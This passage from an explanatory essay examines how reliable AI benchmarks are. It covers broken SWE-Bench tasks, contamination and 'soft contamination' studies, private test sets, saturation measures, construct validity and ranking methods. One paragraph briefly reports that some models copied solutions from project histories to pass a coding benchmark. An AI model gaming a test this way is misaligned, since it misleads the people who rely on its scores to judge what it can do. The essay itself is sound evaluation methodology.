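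- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own judgement before looking at the filter's analysis. This route found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept only one way of writing the solution, or descriptions that omit something the tests check. Others have misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Still others have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes.

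Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The model may have passed these because the tests were lax, or because it guessed the hidden requirements or already knew the solutions. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

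Outsiders had found many of the faults long before OpenAI did. The day after the February recommendation, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported on 100 randomly chosen tasks, which its author had examined with help from Claude. The most common problem was lax tests. In another task, the tests required a bug in the project that made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". A reader later commented that an audit of the whole set had found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

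A private test has only a few chosen reviewers to find such faults. If each reviewer has an even chance of noticing each fault, one reviewer misses half the faults and five together miss about 3%. That assumes reviewers miss faults independently of one another, which is optimistic. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), on a very hard test covering many subjects, cites a finding that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

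### What a careful author can do

Someone writing a private test should first decide how large a difference it has to detect. Wang's rule of thumb is that when two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about the same as that of a single score. For models scoring around 70%, about 40 questions are then enough to detect a 20-point difference with 80% power, while a five-point difference takes about 660. The smaller test may be enough for someone choosing a model for daily work. The test's author should save the result for every question, to compare later models with earlier ones question by question, and should count variants of one problem as a group.

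An author who can't split a single pool of questions at random and has to match an existing benchmark should measure the difficulty again after choosing the questions, with people who didn't help choose them. Older models that can't have seen the public questions, like those used to check GSM1k, provide a baseline. If one of them scores seven points lower on the private set than on the public one, and the suspected model scores eight points lower, memorisation probably explains little of the suspected model's drop, although both figures have sampling error.

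To avoid the bias from keeping only failed tasks, the programmer can record every task, including those the model solves. If retesting all 100 is too much work, they can keep the 40 failures and a random 15 of the 60 successes, and count each of the 15 four times. On a new attempt, today's model then scores 60% on average, and so does next year's if it is equally good. The first attempts are used only to choose the tasks, not to score any model. The test still has plenty of hard tasks, but only 55 tasks in total.

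Faulty scoring is easier to find if the author writes two different correct solutions and one incomplete solution to each task, then checks that the scoring program accepts the first two and rejects the third. A second person should also solve each task without seeing the reference answer. Once models have taken the test, the author should read some of their successes as well as their failures, because reading only failures won't reveal scoring that accepts wrong answers. Any correction should be applied to every model's score. AI agents can help find faults, as they did for OpenAI, but the author of a private test should use an open model on their own computer so that the questions and answers don't reach a model developer.

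Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every coding leaderboard to publish an audit trail with the results of audits and leakage checks, any hidden requirements, and a second score on a cleaner subset. Someone who writes a private test can publish most of this without revealing a question. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a recheck of Humanity's Last Exam, shows one way to define the subset, by labelling each item as correct, revised or still uncertain. If leaving out the uncertain items reverses the order of two models, the test doesn't show which one is better.

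## What success on unseen questions says about general capability

Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 new school-level word problems that its developer has never seen. People might draw three conclusions from this:

- The model did not recall the answers.
- It can do problems of this type.
- It has a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning or intelligence.

The questions were secret, which is good evidence that the model did not recall the answers and that its score measures how well it solves problems of this type. The test provides little direct evidence of general ability, because all 1,000 problems are alike and the model may have trained on thousands of others like them. Similarly, a pupil who has worked through twenty years of past papers can do well in this year's exam but still struggle with unfamiliar kinds of problems.

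Developers can train for a type of question without using any test items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trains on the closest ones. The researchers took these examples only from the benchmarks' training portions and removed test material from the data, and the models still improved. Because this involves no contamination, private versions of these benchmarks would probably show the improvement too.

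### Practice that a private twin can't detect

Spiesberger and colleagues' paper on soft contamination, from February 2026, has the most detailed evidence on this kind of practice. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test questions. They covered all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. The team turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the list u for a test question with the list v for a training text by computing their cosine similarity,

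u · v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 of the closest matches in each of five training datasets. It counted a match as a duplicate if the training text contained the same task, a broader task that included it, or the key idea needed to solve it.

The search found a duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP. The team calls these figures lower limits, because it searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But judging errors can also inflate the figures. If the process wrongly accepted one in 200 unrelated pairs, checking 100 pairs per question would produce a false duplicate for about 40% of the questions. In a hand-checked sample, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs, although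 a stronger model then rechecked the pairs it had accepted. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. It is also less surprising, because MBPP's exercises are so basic.

To measure the effect of duplicates, the team split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark each time to check whether any gain carried over. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training material. The table shows accuracy in percent.

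| Benchmark and training material | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
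| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR questions are murder mysteries that a program builds from a tree of clues, and the model must decide which of two suspects is the murderer. For the semantic duplicates in the table, the team changed the clues about the innocent suspect and generated a new story. Practising on these duplicates raised the model's accuracy on mysteries it had not practised on by 22 points, but hardly changed its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that a gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

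The model did equally well on both halves of MuSR, so duplicating particular test questions seems to have made no difference. It had apparently learned to handle mysteries built this way. New mysteries from the same program that duplicated no test questions would probably have worked as well. The team found that training on the most similar texts in Olmo 3's data had little effect, but the data contained no puzzles like MuSR's.

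The unpractised half of MuSR is in effect a private twin. After training on exact copies, the model scored 87.9% on the half it had practised and 87.3% on the other. An evaluator who saw this 0.6-point gap would rightly conclude that the model was not relying on memorised answers, but would not learn that training had just raised both scores by more than 20 points. With exact copies of MBPP, the gap was 14 points, which a private twin would have revealed.

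The formula for contamination shows why. Suppose practice with a type of question adds t to a model's accuracy on all such questions. Its private score is then a + t. If it has also seen a share c of the public questions and answers those with accuracy m, its public score is a + t + c(m − a − t), and the gap between the two is

c(m − a − t)

Practice raises the private score by t but the public score by only (1 − c)t, so it narrows the gap between them. This is because memorised answers add less to the score of a well-practised model.

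Whether the 87% score is inflated depends on what it is used for. Someone who needs murder mysteries solved can rely on it, but it would mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of reasoning if the skill doesn't carry over to other problems.

The evidence that the improvement doesn't carry over to related benchmarks is weak, as the team acknowledges. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions and so isn't a close match. Only MBPP had a closely related benchmark that the model could do reasonably well, the programming test HumanEval. The score there rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance may account for some of the gain, but the result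 points to broader learning rather than shallow generalisation.

The team also tried a smaller dose. It trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery in one half of the set. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than those trained without them. Olmo 3's difference arose partly because the model without duplicates got worse during training. The team calls this dose realistic because it matches the rate at which duplicates of an MBPP problem occur in Olmo 3's data, about 4 in 10,000. But MBPP's exercises are unusually common, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The models also got a lot of practice at one narrow skill, since one in twenty of their training examples was a murder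 mystery.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each score alongside a related benchmark on which the model does well above chance. They also raise an objection to their own project, which is that generalising to unfamiliar tasks may hardly matter in practice if developers can train models on every common one. They answer that developers should then be open about doing this, and that even very good coverage of familiar tasks may not amount to the ability to handle new ones.

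### Whether private tests last longer

If developers can train for a type of question, a private test could stop separating the best models about as quickly as a public one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for a difference between the two in a study of 60 benchmarks. They measured saturation from the scores of the five best models on each. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, they calculate

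SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are far apart relative to the uncertainty (SE). On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. The SE was 3.4 points, so the index was 0.92, which counts as very high saturation in the study. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

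The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, but this one divides by √n, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. MATH-500's 500 questions therefore count as about 22. With the usual formula, SE would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low. They checked this choice and found that it hardly affects the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same class. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. They also found that larger benchmarks are less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, since a larger n lowers SE and therefore the index.

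The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and it rejects the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, there is a 6% chance that four picked at random will include none that are. So even if none of the private ones had been saturated, a simple count would not have shown a significant difference. The index is more detailed than a count, but with only four private benchmarks it could reliably detect only a very large difference. The advice not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful may well be right, but this comparison adds little support for it.

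Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. A private test of simple sums would saturate immediately, because every strong model can do them. A leaked test can still separate models if only some of them have memorised it. LiveBench adds new questions every month, yet it has an index of 0.99, because its top five models are within about one point of each other, at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the test was sound and the models have mastered the task. A private test that saturates may still have kept memorised answers out of the scores.

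### ZeroPath's private security test

A test drawn from real work can give a different picture of progress from the public benchmarks. ZeroPath, a start-up, uses language models to search companies' code for security flaws. Its co-founder Valentine (2025) reports in *On Recent AI Model Progress* that replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 brought a large improvement on ZeroPath's internal tests. The next two versions of Claude brought small improvements. No other new model made a significant difference to the test results or to the number of new bugs the company's developers could find, though scores on SWE-bench and other public benchmarks kept rising. Founders of other AI start-ups told Valentine similar stories.

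One of the three explanations Valentine considers is that AI companies train on the tests and hide it. They have strong incentives to, and almost every benchmark they reported with a new model had public questions. Valentine thinks cheating probably explains some but not all of the difference. Other evidence suggests that the models really had improved on short questions. The search company Kagi has its own test and says the questions are not online. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69% on it and the older GPT-4o scored 48%.

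Another explanation is that the benchmarks measure the wrong things. Most are like school exams, with self-contained puzzles that a model can solve in a few hundred words. To find a serious flaw, a model has to explore a project too large to read at once, work out what the program should protect, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails. Valentine expected to learn more from watching Claude play the video game Pokémon, where it has to remember things from half an hour earlier.

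The third explanation is that the models had the ability but did not use it as ZeroPath wanted. ZeroPath's customers have more security warnings than they can handle and want to hear only about flaws that an attacker could exploit. When ZeroPath explained this to the models, they still reported harmless code as a "potential" problem. Valentine suspects that training for conversation had taught them to sound clever by pointing out possible faults. Such a test measures how well a model follows instructions as well as how well it finds flaws.

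There are also reasons to doubt the plateau itself. Valentine doesn't report scores or the number of test cases. The internal test had already begun to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have had little room left to show further gains. ZeroPath had built its software around earlier models, and the new reasoning models may have needed different prompts. Finding flaws in an unfamiliar project can take an expert days, so progress on much shorter tasks might not yet have made a difference.

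AI has since become very good at finding security flaws. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* reported that an autonomous system from the company XBOW had reached the top rank on HackerOne, a site where companies pay outsiders to report them. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The same month, the programming language PHP needed emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

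A flat result over a few months was a poor guide to the next year and a half, though Valentine may have been right about the models of early 2025. The cause of the later success is less clear. The models may have become more capable in general, or developers may have trained them specifically for security work, though a company that only wants its code checked doesn't need to know which.

### Testing many kinds of task

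No single test can establish general ability, but a broad collection of tests can provide evidence for it. A set of different tests is a sample of all kinds of task, just as 1,000 word problems are a sample of all such problems.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's average accuracy over many kinds of task, and its accuracy varies from one kind to another with a standard deviation of σ. If the evaluator picks k kinds at random and asks m questions of each, the standard error of the average score is at most about

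√(σ²/k + 0.25/(km))

Suppose a model's accuracy varies across kinds of question with a standard deviation, σ, of 20 points. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions of one kind, the standard error of its estimate of general accuracy is 20 points, and a million more questions of that kind would barely reduce it. If the 1,000 questions are split evenly among 25 kinds, the standard error is about 4 points. An author who wants to make a general claim should therefore include more kinds of question instead of more questions of the same kind.

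Nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks to pick from at random. Test writers choose tasks that are easy to write down and score, which leaves out much of what people do at work. Success in real work helps to fill this gap, because the tasks come from people who need them done. Microsoft's repairs are evidence of this sort, since the company had no reason to fix flaws that weren't real. But it is hard to work out a success rate from such cases, because people tend to report successes more than failures.

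Using varied tests also weakens the objection that developers train for the tests. The researchers who selected training data by its similarity to benchmarks found that aiming at one set of benchmarks produced narrow skills, while aiming at a diverse set seemed to produce broadly useful ones. A developer who trains for enough different kinds of task may therefore end up with a generally capable model. The evaluator can check whether this has happened by adding a few private tests of kinds the developer is unlikely to have anticipated.

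Scores on existing benchmarks are closely correlated. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a model's results on five benchmarks, along with other models' results, to predict its remaining scores. Half the predictions were within 3.9 points of the true scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions put them in the right order 92% of the time. This is what one would expect if a few broad abilities accounted for most scores. However, the method predicts results on benchmarks that other models have already taken, so its accuracy may not extend to a new kind of task such as ZeroPath's.

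### What agreement between tests can mean

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, which reviews 445 research articles, warns that a high score on a test of "intelligence" may be irrelevant or misleading if the test lacks construct validity. Keeping the questions private does not improve construct validity, so a private multiple-choice test labelled as a test of reasoning may still mostly measure knowledge.

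*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from the social sciences. Results from tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If several mathematics benchmarks rank models in the same order, but a test of tact ranks them differently, the mathematics benchmarks probably measure something specific in common.

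The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model. It assumes that model i's score on test j is

xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the average score on the test, θᵢ is the model's level of some hidden ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. If one θ for each model explains its scores on many tests, the tests have something in common. The calculation can't identify what that is. If some developers prepare their models for all the well-known benchmarks and others for none, θ will partly measure preparation.

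*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the two criteria to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It grouped the benchmarks by what their creators say they measure and compared how each one ranked the models. Rankings from knowledge tests and reasoning tests agreed with each other about as closely as rankings from tests of the same kind. A single ability estimate for each model predicted which individual questions it would get right almost as well as separate estimates for knowledge and reasoning.

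A single broad ability would produce this result, but so could differences in size, since the models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion weights. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so rankings over such a range would agree even if two leading models had quite different strengths. Desai and colleagues did not separate the effects of general ability and more specific skills, but suggest doing so in future work. For now, their result gives more reason to distrust the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" than to believe in one general ability.

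Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, the team found that a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Formats included multiple choice, short answers checked by a program, and free answers graded by another model. If an evaluator runs ten private multiple-choice tests in ten subjects, the results may therefore agree closely partly because the format is always the same.

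Some tests also seem to measure something other than their stated subject. One question in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Writing new, secret BBQ questions would not fix this problem.

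### Rankings and equal preparation

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks people expect the wrong thing of them. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the scores. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers instead put the data online and competed over it for years, yet the field made great progress.

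The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. The models that did best on ImageNet also tended to do best on many other image datasets, although their accuracy varied between datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset made from noisy web data, and trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If language models behaved this way, a public benchmark would be enough to tell which model is better, and a private one would mainly help measure how inflated the public scores are.

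Hardt does not think the rankings of language models are stable. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites research showing that rankings are stable only if all the models trained on the same data. Language models train on different data, which Hardt compares to an exam for which some students have prepared more than others, so that a weaker student may score higher by cramming.

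Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material for a task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before this training, a model's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure similar skills. Afterwards, the rankings agreed significantly better on all 24. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) got a similar result without a separate set of training examples. It gave each model one example from the benchmark and had it practise on the rest through reinforcement learning. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, differed considerably before this practice and much less afterwards.

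Training every model on practice questions before the test deals directly with the gain from practice, which a private twin misses. Someone writing a private test could set aside some of the questions for this. But the method requires access to a model's weights or a training service from its developer, and using such a service would reveal the practice questions to the developer. It also doesn't measure what most users, such as a company choosing a model for immediate use, want to know, which is how well the model works as supplied, including any preparation its developer has given it.

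Combining many tests into one ranking causes another problem, which Hardt traces to voting theory. Suppose an evaluator ranks two models, A and B, by their average place on three tests. A beats B on two tests and B beats A on the third, so A wins with an average place of 1.33 against 1.67. Now the evaluator adds two weaker models that beat A on the third test but finish last on the others. A drops to fourth place on that test and its average place becomes 2, so B wins with 1.67, though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmark collections in the same way, and that rankings become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tests become more diverse. Averaging scores instead of places would avoid this effect, but the result would then depend on how widely the scores on each test are spread. Publishing the results for each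 kind of task separately avoids both problems and lets readers give most weight to the tasks they care about.
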